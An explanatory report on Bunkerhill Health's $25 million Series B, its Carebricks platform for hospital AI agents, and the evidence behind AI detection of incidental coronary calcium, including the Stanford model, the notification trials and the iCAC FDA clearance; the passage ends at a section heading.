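# Bunkerhill Health's $25 million Series B and its AI agents for hospitals

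## The July 2026 funding round and the terms needed to follow it

Bunkerhill Health is a San Francisco company that sells artificial intelligence software to American hospitals. Its main product, Carebricks, is a platform on which hospitals can build AI agents. An agent is a program that reads patients' records and scans, applies the hospital's instructions to what it finds, and starts the next step of care, such as a referral to a heart specialist, in the hospital's own computer systems. Nishith Khandwala, now the chief executive, and David Eng founded the company in 2019 after working together on heart scans as students at Stanford.

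On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed its funding for the first time. It had closed a $25 million Series B round led by Khosla Ventures, bringing its total funding to $55 million. Garfinkle (2026), in *Bunkerhill Health raises $55 million to put AI agents to work*, broke the news in Fortune and reported that 15 health systems were using Carebricks, including Cleveland Clinic and Mayo Clinic. A health system is an organisation that runs several hospitals and clinics under one management, so 15 customers can mean many more hospitals.

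### Who put the money in

A Series B is, roughly, a startup's second large sale of new shares to professional investors. Seed money comes first and pays for building a product and finding out whether anybody wants it. A Series A usually follows once the company has some customers, and a Series B pays for expanding something that already sells. In each round one firm leads, which normally means that it negotiates the price and invests the most, and the others buy shares on the same terms.

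Khosla Ventures is the firm of Vinod Khosla, who co-founded Sun Microsystems and was an early backer of OpenAI. Sequoia Capital, Felicis, Optum Ventures and Y Combinator also took part. Bunkerhill Health describes these four as continuing investors in its press release of the same day, and what they have published mostly fits that description. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Bunkerhill Health* places the company in the winter 2019 batch of its startup training programme. Sequoia Capital dates its partnership to 2023, the year it led the seed round. Felicis joined at the Series A, also in 2023, according to its essay about the company, *Care at the Speed of Ideas*.

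Unlike the other investors, Optum Ventures is backed by a healthcare company. Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, launched the fund with $250 million for young digital health companies, according to Health Data Management's *Optum launches $250M fund to invest in digital health companies*.

Khosla Ventures appears to be the only new investor in the round. *Bunkerhill Health Funding Information*, a page on the recruitment site Wellfound, lists the other four investors as earlier backers, along with two smaller firms, SV Angel and SciFi VC, but does not list Khosla.

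### Where the $55 million comes from

Bunkerhill Health's Series B was $25 million, but most headlines gave $55 million, the total from every round since the company began. The larger figure is in the headlines of Fortune's article, the company's press release and The Next Web's *Bunkerhill Health raised $55M to put AI agents to work inside hospitals*, whose text gives $25 million for the round. Raising.fi's *Bunkerhill Health Secures $55 Million in Series B Funding* incorrectly gives the total as the size of the Series B. The press release made this mistake easy because it gives the total but never states the size of the new round. Fierce Healthcare's *Fundraising Tracker '26* (2026), a running list in the trade press, includes both figures.

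| Money raised | Amount |
|---|---|
| All rounds to July 2026 | $55 million |
| Less the Series B | $25 million |
| Everything raised before it | about $30 million |
| Less the 2023 seed round | $6.5 million |
| Series A and any other early money | about $23.5 million |

An older figure supports the middle line. Elion's *Bunkerhill Health*, a profile in a directory of healthcare software, puts total funding at $30.4 million. Adding the $25 million Series B gives $55.4 million, which a company would naturally round to $55 million. Bunkerhill must have raised little or no money between that profile and the Series B.

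The $23.5 million figure for the Series A is less certain. Fierce Healthcare counts two earlier rounds, the seed and the Series A. If those were the only ones, the Series A raised $23.5 million, or closer to $24 million using Elion's total. But Y Combinator has backed the company since 2019, for an undisclosed amount, and Zero G Talent, a jobs directory, counts four rounds by 2023. The Series A is therefore best treated as having raised at most about $24 million.

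Sources also disagree on its date. Wellfound gives March 2023 and Zero G Talent gives July. Wellfound also attributes the entire $30 million to this round, which cannot be right if Sequoia led a separate $6.5 million seed round. Elion wrongly labels the latest round "Seed". *Bunkerhill is building the System of Action for Health Systems*, a recruiting page on Standout, describes the Series B as "just closed" but still gives the old total of $30.4 million. Felicis is the only investor source for the date, and it gives only the year.

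### What the company kept to itself

Neither the release nor Garfinkle gives a valuation, the price the investors put on the whole company when they bought their shares. Without it, outsiders can't calculate how much of Bunkerhill the investors bought, which is the money invested divided by the company's value after the investment. To use two hypothetical values, $25 million would buy a quarter of the company at $100 million and a tenth at $250 million. The company also didn't disclose how much each of the five firms contributed. Private companies often withhold these details, so the omission isn't evidence that the price was low or high.

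The Series B label is no substitute for the missing price, because such labels are loose and round sizes vary widely. Rock Health's *Through the (funding) desert, on a round with no name* (2023) found that 41% of digital health funding deals in the first half of 2023 had no label, and explained that an unlabelled round can help a startup put off a cut in its valuation. In June and July 2026, Fierce Healthcare recorded a $107 million seed round for the agent company Trase and a $46 million Series B for xCures, which organises patient records. It also recorded Series A rounds of $35 million and $32.5 million for Lassie and Corner Health, which both sell AI for running doctors' practices. Bunkerhill's $25 million Series B was smaller than all four.

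### What the money is for

Bunkerhill Health says in the release that the money will expand Carebricks, so that health systems can turn a wider range of their own clinical and operational ideas into "production-grade" agents, meaning agents fit for daily use in a hospital. It will also pay for better governance, monitoring and safeguards. Governance covers who in the hospital may approve an agent or change its instructions, monitoring means checking the agent's work once it is running, and safeguards limit what it can do unsupervised. The company has not published a timetable or said how it will divide the money between the two purposes, so outsiders will find it hard to check later whether the second received its share.

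Staff numbers and advertised salaries give a rough idea of how long the funding could last. Y Combinator lists 30 employees and three open jobs at Bunkerhill, with a top advertised salary of $245,000 a year. If all 30 people earned that much, salaries would total about $7.4 million a year, and $25 million would cover them for a little over three years. This estimate leaves out computing, benefits, all other costs and any revenue. It also assumes no hiring, although the company is recruiting.

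### A missed finding on an old scan

The heart attack that Khandwala's father had in 2020 illustrates the problem Bunkerhill says it solves. His cardiologist told the family that an earlier scan had already shown a raised risk. The sign was calcium, according to *Partnering with Bunkerhill Health*, an essay by Lin, the Sequoia partner who led the seed investment. Calcium deposits in the heart's arteries show up on a CT scan, which builds a picture of the inside of the body from many X-ray images, and people who have them run a higher risk of a heart attack.

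Doctors call a sign like this an incidental finding when it turns up on a scan ordered for some other reason. Suppose a patient has a chest CT because of a cough. The radiologist looks at the lungs, answers the question about the cough, and the scan goes into the archive with the calcium visible on it. Following up on the heart was nobody's job, so nobody was exactly careless. Felicis recounts that a Stanford cardiologist had noticed the same thing across his heart attack patients, many of whom had had chest CTs years before for unrelated reasons. The family's experience shows that the information existed and that no one used it, but one case cannot establish that earlier treatment would have prevented the attack.

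Software can attack this at two points, and the company has worked on both.

The first is measurement. An algorithm here means a trained model that does one fixed job, turning a scan into a number such as a calcium score. Bunkerhill also has algorithms for parts of the body other than the heart. One is BunkerHill BMD, which the *510(k) Premarket Notification* record of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, classifies as a bone densitometer, a device for measuring bone density. The FDA cleared it in April 2025 as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which is the test for 510(k) clearance. Such a tool is fairly easy to check, because its numbers can be compared with those from an established method.

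But a calcium score helps a patient only if someone acts on it. That person has to see the score, find out whether the patient already takes medication or sees a cardiologist, decide whether the score is high enough to matter, and then make the call or write the referral. A busy hospital may have nobody to do this. Lin says the company ran into this problem after it had begun taking algorithms through FDA clearance and installing them, because health systems didn't have the time or resources to deploy AI tools one by one.

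An agent is meant to do the work that comes after the number. Bunkerhill Health said in January 2026 that agents built on Carebricks "reason across data, make contextual decisions, and take appropriate action within existing systems". These systems are mainly the electronic health record, or EHR, the software that holds patients' notes, test results, orders and referrals. Epic is a leading US supplier of EHRs. An agent needs the record to learn what is already known about the patient and then to place the referral or message where staff will see it.

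According to Elion, CareBlocks, an earlier Bunkerhill product, uses image models to look for incidental findings on scans and language models to pull findings out of radiologists' reports. The scan analysis is the only step in the process that is measurement in the narrow sense. The software then checks each patient's history in the EHR against clinical guidelines and drops the people who need no follow-up. For the rest, it alerts the patient and the care team and tracks whether the follow-up takes place.

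An agent can contain an algorithm, and the two can fail separately. A faulty algorithm gives the wrong score, but even with the right score, an agent can misread the patient's history or send the referral to a clinic that never opens it. Algorithms and agents should also be counted separately. Garfinkle reports nine FDA-cleared algorithms on the platform and 22 agents at a single customer, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), so many of those agents presumably work without a cleared algorithm of their own.

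Bunkerhill's agents also differ from the AI that most doctors have met so far, which drafts notes and summarises records. The Next Web's *Agentic AI is moving from drafting doctors’ notes to routing their patients* draws this contrast. A doctor still has to read and sign a draft note, but when an agent moves a patient up or down a waiting list, the patient's care has already changed, and someone has to notice if the agent was wrong.

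Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is one of the jobs the company advertises for its agents. Its example is an agent for nephrology, the specialty that treats kidney disease. A kidney clinic may have far more referrals than appointments, and seeing patients in order of arrival can leave a very sick patient behind several who could safely wait. The agent ranks patients by severity, moves the urgent ones forward and sends others to a video appointment. The company says average waits at UTMB fell by more than half.

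Other agents do administrative work rather than help with diagnosis. Some maintain registries, the lists hospitals use to follow patients with a particular disease or procedure over time. Others handle prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before it will pay for certain treatments and tests. Hospital staff collect the relevant notes and results, send them to the insurer with a request, and often have to answer questions or appeal a refusal. The work is slow and repetitive, and it can delay treatment. The company's investors have interests on both sides of prior authorization, because Optum's parent, UnitedHealth Group, also owns UnitedHealthcare, one of the insurers that hospitals must ask for approval.

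## From 2017: finding heart disease on ordinary chest scans, and the trials of acting on it

The Stanford project that led to Bunkerhill began in 2017, three years before Khandwala's father had his heart attack. Technologists measured the calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans by hand. Khandwala, Eng and their colleagues wanted software to do it, even on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Researchers now have good evidence that software can find the calcium and that telling doctors about it leads to many more prescriptions, but nobody has yet shown that doing so prevents heart attacks.

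### How a calcium score works

Coronary calcium is a by-product of atherosclerosis, the disease in which fatty plaque builds up in artery walls. Patel and Williams (2026), in *Coronary artery calcium score*, explain that plaque goes through cycles of injury and healing, and that calcium settles in it fairly late. A calcium score therefore tracks the overall amount of disease but misses young, soft plaque, so someone with no visible calcium may still have a diseased artery.

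The standard number is the Agatston score. A CT scan records how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and denser material scores higher. A technologist or a program marks every spot in the coronary arteries that reaches 130 units, measures its area, and gives it a weight according to its densest point. The weight is 1 for a peak of 130 to 199 units, 2 for 200 to 299, 3 for 300 to 399, and 4 for 400 or more. The score adds up all the deposits on all the slices of the scan:

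Agatston score = sum of (area in mm² × density weight)

For example, a patient might have two deposits. One covers 5 mm² and peaks at 250 units, so it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. The other covers 12 mm² and peaks at 420 units, so it contributes 12 × 4 = 48. The patient's score is 10 + 48 = 58.

Doctors usually read the score in bands. *Automated coronary calcium scoring using deep learning with multicenter external validation* (Eng, Chute and colleagues, 2021), the main paper from the Stanford project, used five: 0, 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 400, and above 400. The threshold at 100 mattered most because the US cholesterol guideline of the time recommended a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, from that score up, and a patient with a score of 58 fell below it.

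Getting a score normally takes a dedicated heart scan, which most insurance plans didn't cover when Eng and colleagues were writing. But hospitals already capture the heart on many CT scans done for other reasons. Patel and Williams estimate that about 24.5 million US CT scans covered the chest in 2023, not counting heart scans. They also cite a pooled analysis of 94 studies in which 52% of patients with a chest CT had coronary calcium. In a related analysis, patients with calcium were about 2.6 times as likely as those without it to have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event. According to Eng and colleagues, up to 80% of radiologists' reports on such scans don't mention the calcium.

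Like the Stanford cardiologist, researchers in Beijing found earlier chest CTs among heart attack patients. In *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked back at 231 people with a first heart attack who had also had a chest CT in the year before doctors examined their arteries. The scans of 216 of them showed calcium. This is weaker evidence of missed chances for prevention than it may seem, because 72% of the scans in the whole study were from the last month before the artery examination, which left little time for a statin to work. Many people of that age also have calcium without having a heart attack.

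### Why an ordinary chest scan is harder to score

The heart moves during a scan. For a dedicated scan, staff attach electrodes to the patient's chest and the scanner times its pictures to the heartbeat, which is called gating. An ordinary chest CT is non-gated, so the arteries come out blurred.

Blur especially distorts an Agatston score because the weights change in steps. If the 12 mm² deposit in the example spreads to 16 mm² and its peak falls from 420 to 280 units, it contributes 16 × 2 = 32 instead of 48. If the 5 mm² deposit also fades below 130 units, it no longer counts, and the same patient scores 32 instead of 58.

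Radiology departments also often store chest scans in slices about 5 mm thick, compared with 2 to 3 mm for calcium scans. Each point in the image is an average over the thickness of the slice, so a speck of calcium surrounded by soft tissue looks less dense than it is. Other scan settings can raise the calcium score, and the dye that doctors inject for some scans can hide calcium.

Ordinary scans can still be useful. Patel and Williams report a very high pooled correlation, 0.96, between non-gated and gated scores across 15 studies. But a correlation only measures whether two numbers rise and fall together. If every ordinary scan gave half the true score, the correlation would be perfect, but many patients with true scores above 100 would be scored below it.

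### The Stanford model and its tests

Eng and colleagues built two models, one for gated scans and one for ordinary ones. Both start with a neural network that goes through the scan slice by slice. For each pixel, it estimates how likely the pixel is to show coronary calcium and which of four arteries it belongs to. The network has to distinguish the coronary arteries from the aorta and heart valves, where calcium looks similar but doesn't count. The software then joins neighbouring calcium pixels into deposits and calculates the score from their area and density.

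On gated scans, the software's scores for 79 test patients fell into nearly the same bands as the manual ones, with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a five-day trial on 55 new patients in September 2018, the software took an average of 3.5 seconds a scan, while manual scoring took 261 seconds.

For ordinary scans, the software also picks the five slices with the most calcium and describes each with four numbers: the total calcified area, the highest density, the area weighted by density, and the number of deposits. A second model, made of decision trees, uses these twenty numbers to place the patient in one of the five bands. Because the team trained this model on the correct answers from gated scans, it could learn to correct for what ordinary scans tend to miss.

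The study's best feature is its source of correct answers. The researchers looked for patients who had had both kinds of scan, and treated the gated score as the correct score for the ordinary scan. Such patients are scarce, so the datasets are small. The abstract gives 341 training scans, but the paper's two training sets, 151 from Stanford and 163 from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a US heart study, add up to 314. The mismatch is probably a typo that swapped two digits.

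Four outside organisations then ran the model on their own patients, without sending any scans to Stanford. The table shows how many patients the model caught among those with a gated score of 100 or more. The patient counts are calculated from the percentages Eng and colleagues published.

| Test set | Patients | Gated score of 100 or more | Found by the model | Share found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
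| Stanford | 42 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 0.84 |
| MESA | 46 | 21 | 15 | 71% | 0.52 |
| University-affiliated health system | 22 | 14 | 13 | 93% | 0.80 |
| Latin American radiology company | 75 | 32 | 29 | 91% | 0.68 |
| Academic centre | 71 | 26 | 23 | 88% | 0.64 |
| Another academic centre | 135 | 50 | 37 | 74% | 0.58 |

Across the four outside organisations, the model found 102 of 122 such patients. It raised few false alarms, as at least 88% of the patients it placed at 100 or above in every test set belonged there. This made it a good way to find people to follow up, but the patients it missed made it a poor way to rule anyone out. The largest outside site had the weakest result of the four, which is a little worrying.

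The weak MESA result is hard to attribute to calcium growth between scans or to unfamiliar data. MESA's participants had both scans on the same day, whereas up to a year could pass between a patient's two scans at the other sites, and the model had trained on other MESA scans. The paper's margin of error for the 71%, from 58 to 85%, is also too narrow. It appears to be based on all 46 patients, when only 21 had high scores. With 21, the range is more like 50 to 86%.

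MESA also gave the team a chance to test how much the choice of "truth" matters. Earlier studies had mostly compared software with a radiologist who outlined the calcium on the same blurred scan. Eng and colleagues tried both comparisons on a baseline version of their model, without the decision trees. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. For scores of 100 or more, the baseline got 0.88 against the radiologist's outlines and 0.48 against the gated scans. (A table in the paper has 0.458 for the lower figure, but the percentages beside it work out at 0.48.)

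The patient counts explain the gap. On the ordinary scans, the radiologist's outlines put 8 of the 46 patients at 100 or above, and the baseline model caught 7 of them. The gated scans put 21 patients at or above that level, and the baseline model had still caught only 7. The software and the radiologist agreed because they were missing the same people. Adding the decision trees raised the count from 7 to 15, a large improvement, but the experiment also shows that a weak reference can make a model look more accurate than it is.

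These results are for a research model. Bunkerhill later tested a commercial version for the FDA, and other groups have since taken the approach further. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based coronary calcium quantification successfully identified patients who could benefit* (Cheng, 2026) describes a model that Hagopian and colleagues developed on scans from Veterans Affairs hospitals. The model's scores predicted which patients went on to have cardiovascular events. Eng and colleagues had called for this kind of study.

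### Telling doctors and patients

In a randomized project called NOTIFY-1, the Stanford group tested whether telling patients and their doctors about the calcium leads to treatment. Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*, went back to chest scans from 2014 to 2019. The algorithm found calcium in 424 of 2,113 patients who had no known artery disease and no statin prescription. Chart review ruled out more than half of these patients. A radiologist looked at the scans of the remaining 194 and confirmed calcium in 173, so about one flag in nine was wrong at that stage.

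The researchers randomized the 173 patients, notifying 86 of them and their primary care clinicians. Each notification included a picture of the patient's own calcium and the guideline's advice on statins. The other 87 patients got usual care. After six months, 44 patients in the notified group (51.2%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 in the other group (6.9%).

Roughly one in every two or three notifications led to a prescription that would not otherwise have been written. Notified patients also had more testing, with 15.1% having a test for coronary disease, compared with 2.3% of those who were not notified. Patel and Williams add that the extra tests were mainly stress tests, that invasive examinations of the arteries did not increase, and that cholesterol fell in the notified group.

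The algorithm had read the scans of both groups in the trial, and a radiologist had confirmed calcium in everyone randomized. The groups differed only in whether anyone passed on the finding. A radiologist who found the same calcium and sent the same picture would presumably have had the same effect. The software helped by making it practical to search thousands of old scans that nobody was going to open again. Eng and Khandwala were co-authors, so people with a stake in the algorithm helped run the trial, though statin prescriptions are a fairly objective measure.

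A follow-up trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, used new scans instead of old ones. Dudum, Jain and colleagues, again including Eng and Khandwala, published it as *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* in *Circulation* in November 2025. Stanford Health Care's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial* describes the design. The team picked patients from completed orders for chest CTs, checked their records, and had a radiologist confirm the calcium. Patients had to be under 85, in active care at Stanford, and not already taking a statin or another cholesterol-lowering drug. The team then assigned them in equal numbers to notification or usual care, balancing the groups for existing artery disease.

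The trial began in January 2024 and enrolled 202 people, according to BiotechHunter, a directory that copies entries from the US trial registry. In the notification group, the patient's cardiologist, or primary care doctor if there was no cardiologist, got a message in the electronic health record with images of the calcium. The patient also got a message through Stanford's online portal. In the usual care group, the radiologist's report might still mention calcium. The researchers planned to notify these patients too at the end of the trial if notification worked, according to Syfrah, another copy of the registry.

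Neither Stanford's listing of the paper nor the American College of Cardiology's page for a recorded interview about the trial, *ACCEL Lite*, gives the statin rates. The design is still informative because sending a message just after the scan is much closer to what a hospital would do every day than searching five-year-old files. Stanford also ran a sister trial for patients with known artery disease who were not on cholesterol treatment. It enrolled 233 people and finished in March 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Notification of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium in Patients With Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*.

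The best independent support for NOTIFY-1 comes from AI INFORM, a study at Mass General Brigham in Boston. It used an algorithm from Nanox.AI, a Bunkerhill competitor that also helped fund the study. The study's poster, on Nanox's website, covers 660 patients aged 40 to 75 with calcium on a chest CT from the previous three years. Most were not on cholesterol treatment, and the few who were being treated still had high cholesterol. The researchers told only the clinicians about the calcium, by email and by an alert in the health record.

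At six months, 42.5% of patients in the notified group had started or intensified cholesterol treatment, compared with 10.1% under usual care. At twelve months, the figures were 62.7% and 19.1%. LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notified group and 4 mg/dL under usual care. Hall (2026), in *SCCT*, quotes Ron Blankstein, one of the researchers, who interprets the drop as a sign that patients were taking their pills as well as collecting the prescriptions. That seems right. Heart testing did not increase this time, and about 17% of each group had a non-invasive test. Notifying only the clinician may lead to less testing, or the milder cases in Boston may have seemed less urgent, since the median calcium score was only 46.

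So a trial with a different algorithm, a different hospital and nearly four times as many patients found much the same jump in treatment. These results come from only one centre of a trial that Hall describes as ongoing at several. Hall also reports that Nanox's algorithm agreed with radiologists more than 90% of the time on 5,468 chest scans. Those radiologists judged the same non-gated scans as the software, the kind of comparison that made Stanford's baseline model look better than it was.

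Nine patients in the notified group died within twelve months, compared with two under usual care. The poster's conclusions omit this difference. The p-value is 0.035, which researchers would usually call significant, but it needs a lot of caution. If a coin toss had decided which group each of the 11 deaths fell into, a split of 9 to 2 or wider would come up about one time in fifteen. The researchers also compared about a dozen other outcomes, and with that many comparisons, one or two can easily look significant by chance. Five of the nine deaths were not cardiovascular, and it is hard to see how an email about statins would cause them. The deaths don't suggest that notification is dangerous, but they are a good reason for a larger trial to count deaths from every cause.

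### Whether it prevents heart attacks

A message helps the patient only if the doctor prescribes a drug, the patient takes it for years, cholesterol falls, and the lower cholesterol prevents a heart attack that would otherwise have happened. NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM cover these steps only as far as cholesterol. They were far too small and short to measure any effect on heart attacks.

Registry data give some reason to expect a benefit. Slides by Maron (2023), a Stanford cardiologist who worked on the NOTIFY trials, describe a registry at the Walter Reed military hospital that followed 13,644 people for a median of 9.4 years. Among those with high calcium scores, people on statins had fewer heart attacks and strokes. But people weren't randomly assigned to take statins, and those who take them may look after themselves better in other ways.

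*Management of Coronary Artery Calcium and Coronary CTA Findings*, a review of the field, describes the St. Francis trial, which years ago gave 1,007 people either a low dose of the statin atorvastatin or a placebo. All of them had more coronary calcium than 80% of people of their age and sex. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 6.9% of the statin group and 9.9% of the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Among people with calcium scores above 400, the reduction was larger and statistically significant, though subgroup analyses often produce such results by chance.

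Notifying 100 patients like those in NOTIFY-1 puts about 44 more of them on a statin. If the three-point difference is real and applies to them, that would prevent about 1.3 events (3% of 44) over the length of the St. Francis trial. This would be a very good result for a single cheap message, but a trial with 86 notified patients was far too small to detect it, and even a trial with several thousand might be too small.

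In the CorCal Outcomes trial, researchers at Intermountain Health Care in the western United States randomized 5,772 people with no known artery disease, no diabetes and no earlier statin treatment. Half had a calcium scan, and the researchers based their advice about statins on the result. For the other half, they based it on the pooled cohort equations, a standard formula that estimates risk from traditional factors such as age and cholesterol. After 4.2 years, 2.7% of people in each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026).

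That amounts to only about 156 events, fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the estimate is imprecise. The true effect of using calcium scans could be anywhere from 29% fewer events to 38% more. The trial also failed its noninferiority test, so it did not establish that calcium scans were at least about as good as the formula.

The formula led to a statin recommendation more than three times as often as the calcium scan did. But 62% of the people advised to take statins because of their calcium kept to the treatment, against 23% of those advised because of the formula. So the two groups may have ended up with similar numbers of people taking statins, which would partly explain the similar numbers of events. The European release doesn't give the totals needed to check this. ROBINSCA, a larger trial of dedicated scans, also found that calcium scoring reduces the number of people recommended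 for treatment. *Coronary atherosclerosis screening in asymptomatic adults using coronary artery calcium*, a review of such trials, gives the figures for men as 30.7% with a scan and 43.2% without.

CorCal was a fair test of whether calcium scans should replace risk formulas, and its result is discouraging for anyone who wants that. It provides little evidence about whether to notify patients of calcium found incidentally. Its participants had accepted an invitation to have their heart risk assessed, and all of them got advice based on one method or the other, whereas a patient whose calcium turns up on a scan for a cough usually gets no advice unless someone notifies them. Many patients who have ordinary chest CTs are also smokers being checked for lung cancer, who are more likely to have heart disease than the average volunteer. And CorCal's calcium scores came from scans taken for the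 purpose, without the errors that blur causes. There was a hint in the trial that people who know about calcium in their own arteries are more willing to take the pills.

Maron and colleagues designed a trial to settle the question. It is also called NOTIFY, here short for New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday. They planned to enrol 40,000 people with calcium scores above 100, as measured by an algorithm on lung cancer screening scans. For half the patients, both patient and clinician would receive a picture of the calcium. For the other half, only the clinician would be contacted, with a general reminder of the prevention guidelines. The researchers would then count deaths, heart attacks and strokes for about six years.

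Maron's 2023 slides show how the researchers hoped to avoid the expense of recruiting 40,000 people in person. They would find patients and outcomes through health records, insurance data and death records, and ask for a waiver of individual consent. In the slides, the comparison group was to get nothing. It now gets a reminder, which makes for a harder test. The main outcome also changed, from cardiovascular deaths alone to deaths from any cause in the registered version, which is needed given the odd result in AI INFORM.

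This trial seems unlikely to go ahead, though copies of its registry entry differ. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* shows enrolment beginning in March 2026 but no participating hospitals. BiotechHunter lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with completion due in June 2032. Syfrah lists it as withdrawn, meaning it stopped before enrolling anyone, and gives 10 February 2026 as the date of the last update. Syfrah's copy is probably right, since it is the only one that dates its information. None of the three gives a reason for a withdrawal.

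If so, Stanford is not running a large enough trial. Patel and Williams, writing in April 2026, found no published randomized trial of incidental calcium with heart attacks or deaths as its outcome. They said that NOTIFY-PICTURE would follow cardiovascular events for ten years, but with 202 patients it is too small to show whether acting on incidental calcium prevents them. ROBINSCA randomized 43,447 people and has yet to report its cardiovascular events, but like CorCal it tests dedicated scans. UCLA lists a newer trial that is closer to what a hospital agent is for, because it pairs notification of AI-detected calcium with "care facilitation", or help in getting the follow-up done.

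### The 2026 guideline

American cardiologists have decided not to wait for trial results. In 2026 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, with other societies, issued a new guideline on dyslipidemia, or unhealthy levels of fats in the blood. According to Zhou and colleagues, it treats incidental calcium on a non-gated chest CT as objective evidence of early artery disease that doctors must consider when deciding on treatment. The AI INFORM researchers also cite the guideline as support for detecting and reporting such calcium.

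According to Zhou and colleagues, the new guideline also recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment for people with scores from 1 to 99, whatever their cholesterol level. The older guideline set the threshold at 100. The patient in the earlier example, with a score of 58, would now qualify.

The guideline gives hospitals a strong reason to look for calcium on scans they already have, and gives companies like Bunkerhill a strong argument for selling them the software to do it. But it also makes treatment decisions depend on low calcium scores, where ordinary scans are least reliable. Patel and Williams warn that low Agatston scores are less reproducible, and that a small error can determine whether a patient with little calcium is put on lifelong medication. In the MESA test, gated scans showed calcium in 6 of the 13 patients in whom the Stanford model had found none, so a zero from the software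 was not a reliable all-clear.

If 52% of the 24.5 million American chest scans in 2023 showed calcium, that is nearly 13 million scans. Some are of the same people, and many of those people already take a statin, but that still leaves far more patients than clinics could call in one by one. Among outpatients without known heart disease at the Beijing hospital, Zhou and colleagues found calcium in more than half of those aged 60 or over and more than three quarters of those aged 70 or over. They conclude that clinicians cannot act on every incidental finding, so a hospital that starts looking will also need a way to decide whom to call first.

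## 2019 to spring 2026: building the company, FDA clearance and Medicare payment

Lin writes that the Stanford team's algorithm "went nowhere" after it was published. According to Lin, researchers struggle to get scans from other institutions and to navigate the regulations, and hospitals that build or buy their own AI tools often get stuck in experiments that never reach patients.

Khandwala described why hospitals find such software difficult to adopt in Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered cardiac risk screening*. A health system that adopts a new technology has to spend effort and political capital and get its staff to change how they work. Calcium software was especially hard to sell because it didn't replace any existing work. Nobody was routinely searching ordinary chest scans for calcium, and each patient the software found created more work. Khandwala's example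 is a very large health system that runs the software on more than 100,000 scans and gets back a list of 9,000 patients at risk.

Sources date Bunkerhill's founding anywhere from 2018 to 2021, but it was in Y Combinator's winter 2019 batch, so it already existed when Khandwala's father fell ill in 2020 and when the main paper came out in 2021. Lin presents the unused algorithm and the father's heart attack as leading to the company's first product. The heart attack may well have changed what Khandwala thought the company should do, but it can't be why he started it.

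Bunkerhill began by bringing imaging algorithms from the laboratory into clinical use. A consortium of academic medical centres, including the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Emory University and MedStar Health, supplied scans, which the company used to test the algorithms. It also took the algorithms through FDA review and installed them in hospitals.

Bunkerhill needed scans from many places because the Stanford model's results had varied so much between outside organisations that a test at a single hospital could easily have been misleading. The six test sets in the 2021 paper included only 391 patients with both kinds of scan. Bunkerhill assembled nearly twice as many for its first FDA application.

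### How iCAC got its clearance

The FDA cleared the company's first device, iCAC, on 25 April 2023. iCAC estimates coronary calcium on ordinary chest CTs taken without contrast dye, in patients aged 30 and over. The FDA (2023) published its decision letter with the company's seven-page summary, and both show how a 510(k) works.

The applicant first names a predicate, a device already legally on the market that the new one resembles. For its first clearance, Bunkerhill chose HealthCCSng, a calcium program made by Zebra Medical. HealthCCSng is now sold by Nanox, the competitor that helped fund the AI INFORM study.

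The applicant then compares the two devices. They must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Both programs use deep learning to find calcium of at least 130 Hounsfield units on the same kind of scan, and both give the result to a physician as extra information. But HealthCCSng sorts patients into three groups, and its lowest group covers scores from 0 to 99, so it doesn't separate people with no calcium from people with a little. iCAC has four groups: 0, 1 to 99, 100 to 399, and 400 or more. It also reports an exact score and accepts the 5 mm slices common in hospital archives, while HealthCCSng accepts slices only up to 3 mm.

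Bunkerhill tested iCAC on 762 pairs of scans from nine sites. Each pair consisted of an ordinary chest CT and a gated heart CT, which evidently supplied the correct answer. Gated scans are the more demanding kind of reference, and had exposed the weakness of Stanford's baseline model.

To pass, iCAC had to put at least 73% of the scans in the right group, and at least 65% of the scans it placed in each group had to belong there. It put 607 scans, or 79.7%, in the right group and misplaced about 155. Depending on the group, 68.1% to 90.1% of the scans it placed there belonged there.

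The summary doesn't explain why 73% was the right pass mark or show how serious the 155 errors were. Scoring a patient at 105 when the true score is 95 counts as an error, and so does scoring a patient at zero when the true score is 450, but only the second mistake is dangerous. The summary also omits the share of patients with high scores that iCAC missed, although missing these patients was the research model's main weakness. The exact score was one of iCAC's new features, but the published pass marks cover only the score groups.

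The group figures may also look different in daily use, because Bunkerhill made sure that every group was well represented in the test. Suppose a program catches 90% of patients with high scores and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 500 of 1,000 patients have high scores, it raises 475 flags, of which 450 (95%) are right. If only 100 do, the same program raises 135 flags, of which 90 (67%) are right, so a doctor who trusts a flag will be wrong a third of the time.

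Finally, the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. If it is, the company may sell it, as long as the company registers it, follows the manufacturing rules, labels it truthfully and reports any harm the device causes.

FDA clearance here means that the software measures calcium acceptably well for a device of its type, not that it has been shown to benefit patients. In the iCAC test, the software ran by itself on old scans, so its output couldn't affect anyone's treatment. The evidence that patients get more statins comes from the notification trials, and a 510(k) for a measuring tool like this one doesn't require such a trial.

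### The nine cleared algorithms

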